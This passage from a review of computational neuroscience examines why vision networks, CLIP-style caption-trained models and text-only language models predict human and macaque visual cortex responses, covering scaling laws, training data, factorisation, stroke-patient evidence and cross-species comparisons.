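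In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) tested how well DINOv3, a network that learns from unlabeled images, predicted the NSD scans at different points in its training. The correlation between predicted and actual responses, averaged over voxels, rose from 0.03 before training to 0.09 after, and the best voxel reached 0.45. The average reached half its final value after about 2% of the training, and V1 and V2 reached that halfway point sooner than prefrontal areas. At the start, the deepest layers tended to predict the earliest areas best. The usual order, in which earlier layers best predict earlier areas, appeared only with training, so having many layers isn't enough to produce it.

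Training also improves predictions in brain areas that respond selectively to faces, bodies or places. *Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity* reports that a trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, predicts responses in these areas much better than an untrained one.

### Architecture and objective

Architecture seems to matter little once a network has had enough training. Storrs and colleagues found that, after reweighting, the nine architectures they tested differed no more from one another than people did, and deeper networks predicted brain responses no better than shallow ones.

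In *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation*, Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2024) tested 224 networks, comparing ones that differed in one respect. Convolutional networks predicted brain responses about as well as transformers, in which distant parts of a picture can influence each other from the first layer on. The same group's earlier study of 72 networks and 16 visual regions, *What can 5.17 billion regression fits tell us about artificial models*, also found that architecture made very little difference.

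Architecture affects how much training data a network needs. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained more than 600 networks from scratch on datasets ranging from one picture per category to a full collection. They scored the networks with Brain-Score, a public set of tests based on primate brain recordings and behaviour. Standard convolutional networks scored fairly well before any training, and a network with recurrent connections did especially well when pictures were scarce. Transformers started lower and needed more pictures, but with enough data the architectures reached similar scores.

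The evidence on training objectives has changed more over time. *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation* (2014) was a weak test of learning without labels, although its title suggested that labels were essential. The alternatives it tested were biologically motivated models and computer-vision models of the time, some of them untrained.

Later self-supervised networks did much better. *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation* compared them with category-trained networks on two sets of fMRI data. In the front part of high-level cortex, self-supervised networks accounted for 94% of the explainable variance when the pictures showed objects in different orientations, and category-trained networks accounted for 87%. For a set of inanimate objects, the figures were 32% and 28%. Labels therefore don't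 seem necessary. The training objective still matters to some extent, since the study of 72 networks found that categorisation and self-supervision both gave better predictions than other training tasks. But Conwell, Prince and colleagues found that adding captions to the objective made little difference when other factors stayed the same.

### Training images

Conwell, Prince and colleagues found that the largest and most consistent differences in how well networks predicted brain responses came from the pictures used for training. But more pictures don't always help. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* reports that networks trained on about a million ImageNet pictures predicted neurons' responses better than networks with the same architecture trained on 400 million captioned pictures or 3.5 billion from Instagram. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the pictures,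 because the training signal also differed; the captioned pictures, for example, came with text instead of category labels.

In a more controlled test, Raugel and colleagues trained three networks with the same architecture and objective, one on 10 million everyday photographs, one on 10 million satellite images and one on 10 million microscope images of cells. All three predicted brain responses better after training, but the one trained on everyday photographs predicted them best, even in V1. They suggest that this is because such photographs resemble what people see. However, the volunteers in the scanner also viewed everyday photographs, so this network had an advantage on the test pictures whether or not it had become more like a brain.

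The variety of training images probably matters as well. *Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity* found that networks trained only on faces predicted responses in face-, body- and place-selective areas less well than networks trained on a broad range of pictures. In Gokce and Schrimpf's experiments, networks trained on places scored below the trend for general image collections, and training on handwritten digits barely helped.

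### Does better recognition still mean better prediction?

Among the small networks of 2014, those that were more accurate at recognition also predicted IT responses better. Storrs and colleagues found no significant link between accuracy and prediction in the nine networks they compared, but nine is too few to rule out a moderate link.

Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, reported that the relationship had reversed, and networks with higher ImageNet accuracy had become worse at predicting responses in three IT datasets from Brain-Score. The team found the same trend when they tested 135 networks on other recordings, in which monkeys looked at each picture from many fixation points. This produced a map of the parts of the picture that drove each neuron. The neurons responded strongly to faces, other objects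 and context associated with faces, but the units that fitted them best in a highly accurate network responded strongly to the background.

Linsley and colleagues also trained six networks with an extra penalty that pushed them to rely on the parts of a picture that people find important, as measured in an online game. These networks predicted the recordings better than any others. Because their architectures were ordinary, the team blames the decline mainly on training methods and data.

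The maps come from only 14 pictures per monkey and 95 neurons in face-selective patches, so they may not be typical of IT. However, the Brain-Score data show a similar decline with other pictures. A bigger problem is that most of the networks were ready-made and differed in many ways besides accuracy, so accuracy itself may not explain the decline.

Gokce and Schrimpf avoided this problem by training their own networks, and they found a plateau instead of a decline. They fitted one curve to the scores for brain responses and another to a score for behaviour, which measures whether a network confuses the same objects as primates do. With *C* as the amount of computation used in training, in units of 10<sup>13</sup> arithmetic operations, the curves are

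brain score = 0.48 − 0.55 *C*<sup>−0.16</sup>

behaviour score = 1 − 1.4 *C*<sup>−0.06</sup>

The best possible score on both scales is 1. The curve for the brain score levels off at 0.48, and each tenfold increase in computation removes about 31% of the remaining distance to that value. The curve for the behaviour score approaches 1, but slowly. Each tenfold increase removes only 13% of the remaining distance, so halving it takes about 100,000 times as much computation. Gokce and Schrimpf warn that the curves may not hold beyond the sizes they tested.

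More training pictures helped more than larger networks did, and IT benefited more than V1. Training without labels produced the same plateau.

The plateau and the decline are compatible. If raising accuracy alone produces a plateau, the decline among ready-made networks probably comes from something else that changed as they became more accurate, such as the training data. Either way, making today's networks better at recognition no longer reliably improves their brain scores. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025) continued the dispute.

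### Newer networks for images and video

Results for DINOv3 also suggest that larger networks predict brain responses only slightly better, if at all. Raugel and colleagues found that going from 21 million to 1.1 billion parameters raised the average correlation from 0.096 to 0.107. Predictions improved mainly in higher areas such as prefrontal cortex, and little in V1 and V2. In *Predicting upcoming visual features during eye movements yields scene representations* (2025), a DINOv3 network with 7 billion parameters had an *R*² of 0.12, slightly below the 0.13 of a much smaller version. Three older EfficientNet networks, trained with labels, scored between 0.17 and 0.19. The two studies use different measures and cover different parts of the brain, so their numbers aren't directly comparable.

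Video networks have done better in some tests. Höfling and colleagues compared 47 networks on short videos, and V-JEPA 2, which learns by predicting features of the missing parts of a video, had the highest overall score across visual cortex with both ridge regression and RSA. But several very different networks came close, including CLIP and a network trained to recover the 3D layout of a scene. In most regions, several networks had average scores within the best network's 95% confidence interval, and Höfling and colleagues counted these as effectively equivalent to the best. They also averaged each network's activations over each three-second clip, which discards much of the information about when things happened and may hide an advantage of learning from video.

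*When Model Complexity Matters in Cross-Subject Naturalistic fMRI Prediction* (2026) tested V-JEPA 2 with films. Replacing raw pixels with its features improved most of the eight prediction methods. When the methods received no measured brain activity, the gain was 35% for a ridge regression and 13% for TRIBE v2, a large model that predicts activity at about 20,000 points on the cortex. TRIBE v2 can also take sound and text as input (*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, 2026). However, pixels are an easy baseline to beat, and two networks trained on still images, DINOv2 and CLIP, showed a similar pattern. The gain therefore can't be attributed to learning from video.

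### Factorised scene variables

Lindsey and Issa propose that factorisation may predict a network's brain score where accuracy no longer does. A network factorises object and viewpoint if its activity moves in one direction when the object in a picture changes, and in a perpendicular direction when the camera moves. A simple classifier can then identify the object without interference from the viewpoint, and the viewpoint remains available too. A network that didn't respond to camera movement at all, which is known as invariance, would also avoid the interference but would lose the information about viewpoint.

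To measure both properties, Lindsey and Issa took 100 scenes and made ten versions of each in which only the background changed. They did the same for the lighting, the object's pose and the camera's viewpoint. Write *v* for the variance in activations that one of these variables causes, and *v*<sub>all</sub> for the variance from all sources. Principal component analysis finds the directions that account for 90% of the variance due to everything except that variable, and *v*<sub>shared</sub> is the part of *v* that lies along them. Then

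factorisation = 1 − *v*<sub>shared</sub> / *v*

invariance = 1 − *v* / *v*<sub>all</sub>

For example, if moving the camera causes 10 of the 40 units of variance, invariance to viewpoint is 1 − 10/40 = 0.75. If 2 of those 10 units lie along directions in which other variables also cause variance, factorisation is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8.

Lindsey and Issa compared these measures with how well a range of networks predicted 12 datasets of neurons, voxels and behaviour from macaques and humans. Networks that factorised the four variables more strongly tended to predict the data better. Invariance to background and lighting was also associated with better predictions, but invariance to pose and viewpoint was not, which is consistent with high-level cortex containing pose information. The results held when the team considered only ResNet-50 networks, and when they used RSA instead of regression.

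Factorisation and accuracy together were a better predictor of which networks would have the highest brain scores than accuracy alone. For high-level cortex, brain scores level off or fall as accuracy rises among the most accurate networks, but this pattern disappeared once Lindsey and Issa took factorisation of pose into account.

The brain data also provided evidence. Mathematically rotating the recorded activity so that differences between objects overlapped more with other variation made a classifier much worse at identifying the objects, even though invariance was unchanged.

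The evidence from the networks is correlational. Lindsey and Issa did not test whether training networks to factorise more would raise their scores, though they suggest this as a next step. They also chose the four scene variables by hand, and others might matter more.

### Different networks, similar scores

Many of these comparisons found little difference between convolutional networks and transformers, between training with and without labels, or between V-JEPA 2 and networks trained on still images. Networks reaching the noise ceiling could partly explain the results on the video data from Höfling and colleagues, where the best ridge regression scores matched those between people's brains. But it can't explain the plateau that Gokce and Schrimpf found at less than half of the best possible score, or the 32% and 28% for inanimate objects.

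Conwell, Prince and colleagues found clear differences between the representations of networks with similarly high brain-prediction scores. They suspect that the standard methods are too flexible to detect these differences. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* also cites evidence that the structure that different networks share matches human visual cortex better than the structure specific to any one network.

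## Does training on captions make a vision network a better predictor of the brain?

The image part of CLIP is one of the best predictors of high-level visual cortex, and some researchers took this as a sign that language shapes human vision. But CLIP also learned from far more pictures than earlier networks, so the captions may have contributed little to its success. To separate the two explanations, researchers have compared networks trained on the same pictures. One team also studied people whose strokes had damaged the connections between visual and language areas.

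### How CLIP learns from captions

During training, CLIP receives a batch of pictures together with their captions. The image part converts each picture into a list of numbers, and the text part converts each caption into a list of the same length. CLIP then computes how similar every picture is to every caption in the batch. Write *s<sub>ij</sub>* for the similarity between picture *i* and caption *j*, multiplied by a scaling factor. The loss for picture *i*, which training tries to make small, is

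−ln [ exp(*s<sub>ii</sub>*) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*s<sub>ij</sub>*) ]

The fraction is close to 1, and the loss close to zero, when the picture is much more similar to its own caption than to any other caption. A second term compares each caption with all the pictures in the same way.

Suppose a photograph of a dog on a beach has a scaled similarity of 4 to its own caption, 2 to a caption about a dog in a kitchen, and 1 to a caption about a bus. The fraction is then about 0.84 and the loss about 0.17. Most of that loss comes from the kitchen caption, so the image part has to represent the beach as well as the dog to reduce it. A network that only has to output the label "dog" doesn't need to represent the beach.

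SimCLR, which trains on images alone, uses a loss very similar to CLIP's but pairs each picture with an altered copy instead of a caption. This makes it a good control for CLIP, because a researcher can remove the captions and keep most of the rest of the training the same.

### Why a better score looked like evidence about language

Psychologists have long debated whether language changes what people see. In some experiments, verbal labels influenced how people sorted colours. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Combined evidence from artificial neural networks and human brain-lesion models* that others have challenged these findings. Even a reliable effect on behaviour would not show whether language had changed perception or a later stage of judgement.

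CLIP seemed to offer a way around this problem, because text affects its image encoder only during training. If the image encoder predicts visual cortex better than a network trained without text, people's experience with language may have shaped their visual cortex in a similar way.

Wang, Kay and colleagues reported an advantage for caption-trained networks in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023, using the NSD scans. Their main result, as summarised in *Letting the neural code speak* (2026), was that CLIP models predicted activity in high-level visual cortex more accurately than vision-only networks did. The 2023 paper's title credits two causes, "natural language supervision with a large and diverse dataset", and comparing CLIP with standard vision networks can't separate their effects.

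CLIP learned from 400 million captioned pictures, while networks trained on ImageNet learned from a little over one million. *Data or Language Supervision* (2025) puts CLIP's training set at up to 100 times the size of the one used for DINO, a family of vision-only networks. These differences are a problem for comparisons with CLIP because the choice of training pictures can change a brain score more than architecture or objective does, as the work on vision-only networks showed.

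Matching the pictures would not solve another problem. Chen and colleagues give the example of a hammer and a hand, which often occur together both in sentences and in what people see and do. A network could learn from captions that the two are related, and visual cortex could reflect the same relation without any influence from language.

### Comparisons with the same training images

Wang and colleagues ran one such control themselves, comparing a CLIP-style network with one trained without captions on the same collection, YFCC15M, which has about 15 million captioned photographs. According to Chen and colleagues, the CLIP-style network's advantage shrank. The remaining advantage was mainly in the extrastriate body area and the fusiform face area of both hemispheres, which respond strongly to bodies and faces. One possible reason is that captions often describe what people are doing with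 one another, and training a network only to match two copies of a photograph does less to make it represent these interactions.

Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Assessment of CLIP-Style Language-Aligned Vision Models*, made a similar comparison with Meta's SLIP models, which come in three sizes of the same architecture. Each size has three versions, trained on YFCC15M with SimCLR, CLIP's objective, or both (the version called SLIP). With architecture and pictures held constant, the team found no evidence that captions improved the prediction of fMRI responses in visual cortex, but strong evidence that they improved the prediction of how people said the pictures made them feel.

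*Monkey See, Model Knew* found that networks trained with and without captions predicted the brain about equally well, even though the networks were not strictly matched. Conwell and colleagues tested 13 networks trained on images alone and 10 trained on captioned images, including OpenAI's CLIP models. Both groups had an average score of 0.365 in human high-level visual cortex, and their scores were nearly equal in early visual cortex, at 0.335 and 0.333. The result was similar in macaques, which have no language.

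These findings may conflict less with those of Wang and colleagues than they seem to. The average of 0.365 covers almost 30,000 voxels, so an advantage confined to areas selective for bodies and faces could easily go unnoticed in it.

Defenders of the language explanation can also object that matching the training data puts CLIP at a disadvantage, because vision-language models generally need more data than vision-only networks to do well. OpenAI's CLIP, trained on 400 million pictures, can label ImageNet pictures with 76.2% accuracy without training on ImageNet's labels, but a version trained on the 15 million pictures of YFCC15M manages only 40.4%, according to Chen and colleagues. A null result at the smaller scale therefore doesn't rule out a benefit at the larger one, though it does mean that the original CLIP's high score isn't by itself evidence of a benefit.

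### Predicting what people feel about a picture

The result for behaviour has held up better, though a later study found that captions account for only part of it. *The perceptual primacy of feeling* (Conwell, Graham and colleagues, 2025) used the activations of 180 networks to predict people's ratings of photographs and artworks. People had rated one set of 900 pictures for beauty, pleasantness and arousal, and a second set for beauty alone. The best vision-only network explained 73% of the explainable variance in the average ratings, and the best of OpenAI's CLIP models explained 87%.

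The SLIP models help to show where this difference comes from. For the largest architecture, the gains were:

| Comparison | Gain in share of explainable variance |
|---|---|
| CLIP's objective instead of SimCLR, same pictures | 0.046 |
| Both objectives together instead of CLIP's alone, same pictures | 0.121 |
| OpenAI's CLIP instead of the network with both objectives | 0.121 |

So replacing altered copies with captions adds little, and in the middle-sized architecture it made no significant difference. But adding captions while keeping the altered copies raises the score by 0.167 (0.046 + 0.121). The apparent value of language thus depends quite heavily on what the captions replace. OpenAI's CLIP had a further advantage, which may well be due to its larger and more varied set of pictures.

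It is also unclear what the captions teach. People who post a photograph of a sunset often call it beautiful, so a network that matches pictures to captions may learn directly which pictures people like. Conwell and colleagues consider this likely for CLIP, although OpenAI has not released the training data needed to confirm it. Such a gain would be a real effect of language supervision but would reveal little about whether language alters visual perception.

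### Evidence from stroke patients

Chen and colleagues reasoned that if CLIP fits visual cortex because visual cortex communicates with the language system, damage to the connection between the two should make the fit worse.

They first tested whether CLIP better predicted brain responses in healthy people, using three networks with the same 50-layer ResNet architecture. The first was the image part of OpenAI's CLIP, which learned from whole captions. The second, which they call ResNet, learned from ImageNet's category labels. The third, MoCo, learned from ImageNet pictures without labels.

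The team compared the networks with the brain using RSA. They took each network's dissimilarity matrix from its final pooling layer, where the three networks differed most, and computed a matrix for the brain activity in a small sphere centred on each voxel. To isolate what CLIP adds, they used partial correlation, which removes the part of a correlation that a third variable can account for. With *r<sub>cb</sub>* for the correlation between CLIP and the brain, *r<sub>mb</sub>* for MoCo and the brain, and *r<sub>cm</sub>* for CLIP and MoCo, the partial correlation is

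(*r<sub>cb</sub>* − *r<sub>cm</sub>r<sub>mb</sub>*) / √[(1 − *r<sub>cm</sub>*²)(1 − *r<sub>mb</sub>*²)]

If the three correlations are 0.20, 0.15 and 0.50, for example, CLIP keeps a partial correlation of about 0.15 with the brain. Chen and colleagues controlled for both MoCo and ResNet in this way. They applied the measure to four fMRI datasets:

- 26 hearing people named 95 pictures of objects aloud.
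- 32 people who had been deaf from birth or early childhood named the same pictures in Chinese Sign Language.
- 33 people viewed grey pictures of 14 fruits and vegetables and judged whether each one is typically red.
- The three THINGS volunteers viewed photographs of 720 objects.

In all four datasets, CLIP accounted for part of the brain responses that the other two networks did not. This effect was similar in size in hearing and deaf people, and the data were about three times as likely if the groups do not differ as if they do. So the advantage doesn't depend on hearing or speaking a language. However, this comparison can't separate language from vision, because both groups were fluent in a language. The CLIP effect was stronger in the left hemisphere, where most people's language areas lie, in the three larger groups but not in the THINGS volunteers, one of whom showed the opposite tendency.

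For the 95 objects, the effect was in the left lateral occipital and fusiform areas, which belong to high-level visual cortex. For the fruits and vegetables, it was instead at the left occipital pole, at the very back of the brain, where early visual cortex begins. That is a strange place for the relations between objects in a sentence to appear. The volunteers also saw the fruits and vegetables in grey and had to recall the colours, while the networks received coloured versions because they performed poorly on the grey ones.

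The second part of the study tested 33 people who had had a stroke at least three months earlier, using the same fruits and vegetables. None had major damage to the visual areas under study, and they did the colour task about as well as healthy people, with 90% correct against 92%. The team used diffusion MRI, which tracks how water moves in tissue, to measure the condition of the nerve fibres between the left visual areas and six language areas. Water moves mostly along the length of intact fibres, but less consistently in that direction when the fibres are damaged.

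Patients with weaker connections to the left angular gyrus, a region that links language with information from several senses, tended to have visual activity that matched CLIP less well and MoCo better. After adjusting for the total volume of brain damage, the strength of this connection correlated at 0.41 with the match to CLIP and −0.51 with the match to MoCo. For the connection to the right angular gyrus, which is less specialised for language, the correlations were −0.12 and 0.12, neither significant.

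This is probably the best evidence that CLIP's fit has something to do with language. The networks and the pictures were the same for every patient, so CLIP's larger training set cannot by itself explain why the fit varied with the state of one connection. The result also counts against the idea that language shapes visual cortex only during development. Either the language system influences visual activity while a person is looking, or visual cortex reorganised after the stroke, and the data fit both explanations.

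The statistical support is fairly weak, though. Chen and colleagues tested six connections without correcting for the number of tests. The regression for the left angular gyrus had a *P* value of 0.020, and a standard correction for six tests would require about 0.008. The effect may also be less specific to that connection than it seems, because the fibres leading to two language areas in the temporal lobe also had a positive coefficient for CLIP and a negative one for MoCo. A separate search of white matter across the whole brain, which did correct for multiple tests, found clusters near the left angular gyrus. Fourteen pictures give only 91 pairs for each dissimilarity matrix, so the fit for any one patient is noisy.

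The patient study that Chen and colleagues describe as a causal test is a correlation across people whose strokes differed in many ways. Controlling for the volume of damage removes one of these differences. A stronger test would be to measure the same people before and after temporarily disrupting the connection.

The controls for training data weaken the results further. When the team used CLIP and SimCLR models both trained on YFCC15M, the CLIP effect disappeared in both groups who had named objects, and so did the consistent preference for the left hemisphere. The effect remained in the THINGS volunteers and in the fruit and vegetable data, where it moved to the right occipital pole. Among the patients, the correlation with the left angular gyrus connection fell to 0.34, with a one-tailed *P* value of 0.028, which would be about 0.056 in a two-tailed test. The correlation for the right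 side was 0.18, so the difference between the hemispheres was also much smaller than before. The results with matched training data point in the same direction as the original result, but they are weak evidence on their own.

### From stories to films

If language and vision share representations in the brain, an encoding model fitted to responses to one should predict responses to the other. Tang, Du and colleagues tested this in *Brain encoding models based on multimodal transformers* with five people who had listened to about two hours of stories and watched two hours of silent film clips. They took features from BridgeTower, a network trained on captioned images that processes text and pictures separately in its early layers and together in its later ones.

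They gave BridgeTower the words of the stories without pictures and fitted a regression from its features to the brain responses. They then gave it frames from the films without text and converted those features into the language format, using a linear mapping learned from other captioned pictures. They applied the regression weights from the stories to the converted features to predict the responses to the films. They also did the reverse, fitting the weights to films and predicting responses to stories.

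Transfer worked in many parietal, temporal and frontal areas. Outside visual cortex, a model fitted to stories often predicted the responses to films nearly as well as a model fitted to films. One dimension the two shared ran from people and social interaction to places and objects. Models fitted to films did much worse on stories, perhaps because stories contain abstract ideas and unfold over longer periods than clips of 10 to 20 seconds.

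In visual cortex, the predictions tended to be inverted, rising when the actual response fell. Tang and colleagues could improve the scores by using other scans to identify the voxels that behaved this way and then reversing their weights. One possible explanation is that visual areas invert their tuning when people think about something they can't see, as earlier work had suggested, since the volunteers listened with their eyes closed. The shared code found in this experiment lies mostly outside the areas that CLIP had seemed to explain so well.

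Joint training on text and images improved transfer only a little. The baseline used a text-only language model and a vision-only network, the two from which BridgeTower had started, connected by the same kind of linear mapping. Averaged over the whole cortex, which includes many voxels unrelated to either task, transfer from stories to films gave a correlation of 0.0230 with BridgeTower and 0.0219 with the baseline. From films to stories, the correlations were 0.0097 and 0.0074. Networks trained separately on text and images therefore achieved most of the transfer.

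Networks that process text and pictures together may not be the best predictors of brain areas that respond to both. *Revealing Vision-Language Integration in the Brain with Multimodal Networks* (2024) compared how well networks predicted recordings from electrodes that passed tests for combining vision and language. SLIP models, which process images and text separately and link them only through the training objective, predicted the recordings better than ALBEF, BLIP and Flava, which also combine the two inside the network. The SLIP models were smaller, so size doesn't explain their lead, but differences in training data might.

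### What captions add

A vision network can predict brain responses well without training on captions: V-JEPA 2, which was trained without them, did slightly better than CLIP. When networks are trained on the same pictures, adding captions either doesn't detectably improve predictions of visual cortex or improves them only in certain areas and datasets. Captions more clearly improve predictions of people's ratings, though the benefit varies with the rest of the training.

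Networks with similar scores can still organise their features differently. *Brain Decodes Deep Nets* (2024) found that CLIP's intermediate layers follow the order of the visual areas, while the layers of networks trained to classify or segment pictures are less orderly. Those networks differed from CLIP in their training data as well as their objectives, so we can't tell from this study whether the captions caused CLIP's better order.

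The most useful experiment still to be done is to train vision-only networks on as many and as varied pictures as OpenAI used for CLIP, which both Chen and colleagues and the 2025 study of ratings recommend. If CLIP still predicted responses in visual cortex better than those networks, its captions would be the likely cause. But captions also describe relations that people can learn by looking and acting, so even that result would show only that text is a good source of information about what visual cortex represents. To show that the brain's language system puts that information there, researchers would need more evidence like that from the stroke patients, with more people and many more pictures.

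## Why can a text-only language model predict the brain's response to a picture?

Unlike CLIP's image encoder, a text-only language model receives only a sentence someone wrote about the photograph. Yet features from such models predict responses in high-level visual cortex almost as well as features from vision-only networks. The same models also predict responses in the visual cortex of macaques, which have no language, so even if human visual cortex has taken on some of the structure of language, that can't fully explain the result.

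### From a caption to a predicted response

Adrien Doerig, Tim Kietzmann and colleagues reported the best-known version of this result in 2025, in *High-level visual representations in the human brain*. They used the NSD scans, whose photographs each have five captions written by different people who were not scanned. The team ran each caption through MPNet, a language model adapted to turn a whole sentence into an embedding, which is a list of 768 numbers. Sentences with similar meanings have similar embeddings. The team then averaged each photograph's five embeddings into one.

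The rest of the method is the same as for a vision network. Doerig and colleagues used a form of ridge regression to predict each voxel's response from the 768 numbers, and tested the predictions on 515 photographs that all eight volunteers had seen three times. MPNet was given only the captions, which the volunteers never saw.

The embeddings predicted responses across high-level visual areas on the underside and side of the brain and in the parietal lobe. In every region tested, the scores came close to the agreement between people, meaning the correlation between one person's response at a given voxel and the average response of the other seven. This standard is more lenient than a noise ceiling because the regression fits each person separately and can pick up individual differences that the other seven people's average misses. Some voxels did score above the agreement between people.

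A model fitted this way can also predict brain responses from sentences that have no matching photograph. Doerig and colleagues wrote five sentences about people, such as one about a bearded man smiling at the camera, and five about places, such as a city skyline. Comparing the two sets of predictions identified the areas known to respond more strongly to faces and bodies and those known to respond more strongly to places. Sentences about food identified areas that respond to food. The team chose the sentences by hand, without a fixed procedure, so this result is better seen as a check that the model had learned these familiar response patterns than as a discovery about them.

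The researchers also reversed the regression, predicting the caption embedding from a volunteer's brain activity. They then searched 3.1 million captions from another collection for the one with the closest embedding. The retrieved captions often described the photograph well, but people had already written them, and the brain activity was used only to choose among them. As with any decoding result, this shows only that information about the scene is latent in the activity.

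Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*, repeated the comparison with five other language models and 906 NSD photographs. In areas selective for faces, bodies and places, the best caption embeddings predicted responses only slightly worse than features from vision networks did. With RSA, the two did about equally well, but both accounted for less than half of the explainable variance in the brain's similarity patterns.

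### Whole captions and single words

A sceptic might suspect that the embeddings work simply because they record which objects are present. Doerig and colleagues tested this with RSA, replacing the embedding of the full caption with simpler descriptions:

- a list of ones and zeros for the object categories that COCO's annotators had marked in the photograph;
- MPNet's embedding of those category names in a row;
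- its embedding of only the nouns, or only the verbs, from the captions;
- the average of its embeddings of the caption's words, each processed separately.

The full caption matched the brain better than any of these in every high-level region. The comparison with nouns is a stronger test than the one with category names, because the nouns include locations as well as objects.

Doerig and colleagues conclude that the ability of their language model, MPNet, to combine information across a caption matters for predicting brain responses. The benefit probably doesn't come from grammar, because when they scrambled the order of the words, the new embeddings correlated at 0.91 with the originals and matched the brain about as well. MPNet would therefore probably give similar embeddings to "a dog chasing a boy" and "a boy chasing a dog", although the pictures would be quite different.

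MPNet's advantage over averaged words could also have a simpler explanation. A plain average gives "a" and "on" as much weight as "dog". When MPNet processes a whole sentence, it can give more weight to the words that matter most. This alone could improve the match, even if the model did not relate the words to one another.

MPNet poses a further complication because its developers trained it to give similar embeddings to different captions of the same scene, using data that included COCO captions. The model never received an image, but the photographs determined which captions it learned to treat as alike. That training is useful for predicting brain responses to photographs from the same collection.

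Language models can predict these responses without this training, though it may help. Bavaresco and colleagues tested BERT, which learned to fill in missing words, and GPT-2 and Llama 3.1, which learned to predict the next piece of a text. All three predicted responses in high-level visual areas. Two models adapted to represent the meaning of whole texts, Qwen3 Embedding and KaLM Embedding, did better with both regression and RSA. Doerig and colleagues found no significant differences between language models, but they chose all of their models from a list of sentence encoders. The choice of caption also affects the score.

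The volunteers' task is harder to rule out as a cause, because no dataset of comparable size exists for a different task. They had to remember thousands of photographs, and may have silently described each one to help. Doerig and colleagues acknowledge that this could have made caption embeddings a better model of the responses.

### Training image networks to produce caption embeddings

If high-level visual cortex converts images into something like a caption embedding, a network trained to do the same should resemble it. Doerig and colleagues trained a ten-layer recurrent network to output MPNet's embedding of each photograph's captions, using about 48,000 COCO photographs that were not in NSD. They also trained a control network with the same architecture, random starting weights and photographs to output the object categories instead.

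The caption-trained network matched high-level visual cortex better than the control did. It also contained most of what the control had learned. A simple readout could recover the categories about as well from the caption-trained network as from the control, but it recovered the caption embeddings less well from the control. The team then compared the caption-trained network with 13 others, including two versions of CLIP's image encoder. It had the highest RSA scores, and its lead was significant in every comparison except with one network in one region. Most of the 13 had learned from over a million images.

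This well-controlled experiment shows that caption embeddings are a better training target than category labels. Familiarity with COCO's style of photograph doesn't seem to explain the result, because category training on COCO gave no advantage over category training on a larger collection. But an embedding has 768 graded values, while a list of categories is mostly zeros, so the experiment can't show whether the target has to come from language or only has to be rich in information. The ranking of the 13 networks also comes from RSA without reweighting of features, and Storrs and colleagues found that reweighting can change scores a great deal.

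### Three explanations

People learn words for what they see and talk about it all their lives, which may change how visual cortex groups things. If it does, a language model should predict the grouping.

*Captions describe what is visible.* The annotator who wrote "a man eating pizza" had already recognised the pizza, so the word "pizza" is enough to predict the activity of a voxel that responds to food. On this account, the language model mainly converts the annotator's visual judgements into numbers.

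*Text and images reflect the same regularities.* Things that often occur together in scenes, such as a hammer and a hand, also occur together in sentences. A model that learns from text and a visual system that learns from scenes could therefore independently develop representations with similar structure.

The explanations are compatible, and the last two are especially hard to separate because a caption embedding always combines what the annotator reported with what the model had learned about words. Whole captions predict brain responses better than category names do, which is evidence that captions provide more than a list of objects, but a fuller description of what is visible could also explain this. Conwell and colleagues cite research suggesting that language models no longer predict visual cortex well when the text describes abstract properties of a picture's subject or events that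 unfold over time. This favours the view that captions work because they describe what is visible.

Evidence from language areas fits the idea of shared regularities. *Modeling the language cortex with form-independent and enriched representations of sentence meaning* (2025) reports that when people read captions, vision-network features of the matching photographs predicted activity in their language cortex almost as well as language-model features of the captions did. If good prediction showed that one system had shaped the other, this result would suggest that vision shapes language cortex about as strongly as language shapes vision.

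Language and vision could interact where their areas meet in the cortex. The Gallant Lab's *Visual and linguistic semantic representations are aligned at the border* (2021) reports that categories the brain represents visually just behind the front edge of visual cortex are represented linguistically just in front of it. However, this alignment doesn't show the direction of any influence, and the same regularities could have produced the arrangement on both sides.

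### The same photographs shown to macaques

Macaques can be used to test the first explanation because they have no language. Conwell and colleagues make an argument they call the monkey razor: if language models' success at predicting human brain responses is evidence that language has shaped visual cortex, the models should not do similarly well in macaques.

Their recordings, which served earlier as the example of how to compute a brain score, cover the same 1,000 NSD photographs in four humans and six macaques. Five of the macaques had electrodes in IT cortex, with 394 recording sites in total, and one had 34 sites in V1. Besides the 13 vision-only networks and 10 vision-language models described earlier, the team tested 16 text-only models, which received the average embedding of each photograph's captions. For each model, the team used the layer that predicted best. The average correlations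 between predicted and actual responses were:

| Region | Vision-only | Vision-language | Text-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human high-level cortex | 0.365 | 0.365 | 0.332 |
| Macaque IT | 0.441 | 0.415 | 0.338 |
| Human early visual cortex | 0.335 | 0.333 | 0.178 |
| Macaque V1 (one animal) | 0.341 | 0.348 | 0.107 |

Text-only models predict macaque IT well, even though they learned from human writing. They do much worse in early visual areas, so their success in IT isn't simply due to having enough features to fit anything. Language models that predicted human visual cortex better also tended to predict macaque visual cortex better, with a rank correlation of 0.64. Much the same properties therefore seem to make a language model a good predictor in both species.

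But text-only models come closer to the vision-only score in humans than in macaques, reaching about 91% of it in human high-level cortex and 77% in macaque IT. This could be because language influences responses in the human brain. However, the ratio is also lower in macaque V1 (31%, from a single animal) than in human early visual cortex (53%), so a general difference between the two sets of recordings might explain both gaps. For instance, fMRI mixes the first response to a picture with later feedback, while the main macaque analysis used only the first 150 milliseconds.

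Conwell and colleagues looked for the source of the difference with variance partitioning. They predicted human responses from three sets of features: the macaque recordings, the vision-only network that best predicted human cortex, and the text-only model that did so. With three sets, there is also a part that all of them share. Writing *M*, *V* and *L* for the variance that each set explains when fitted alone, and *T* for what they explain together, this part is

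*M* + *V* + *L* − 2*T* + the three unique parts

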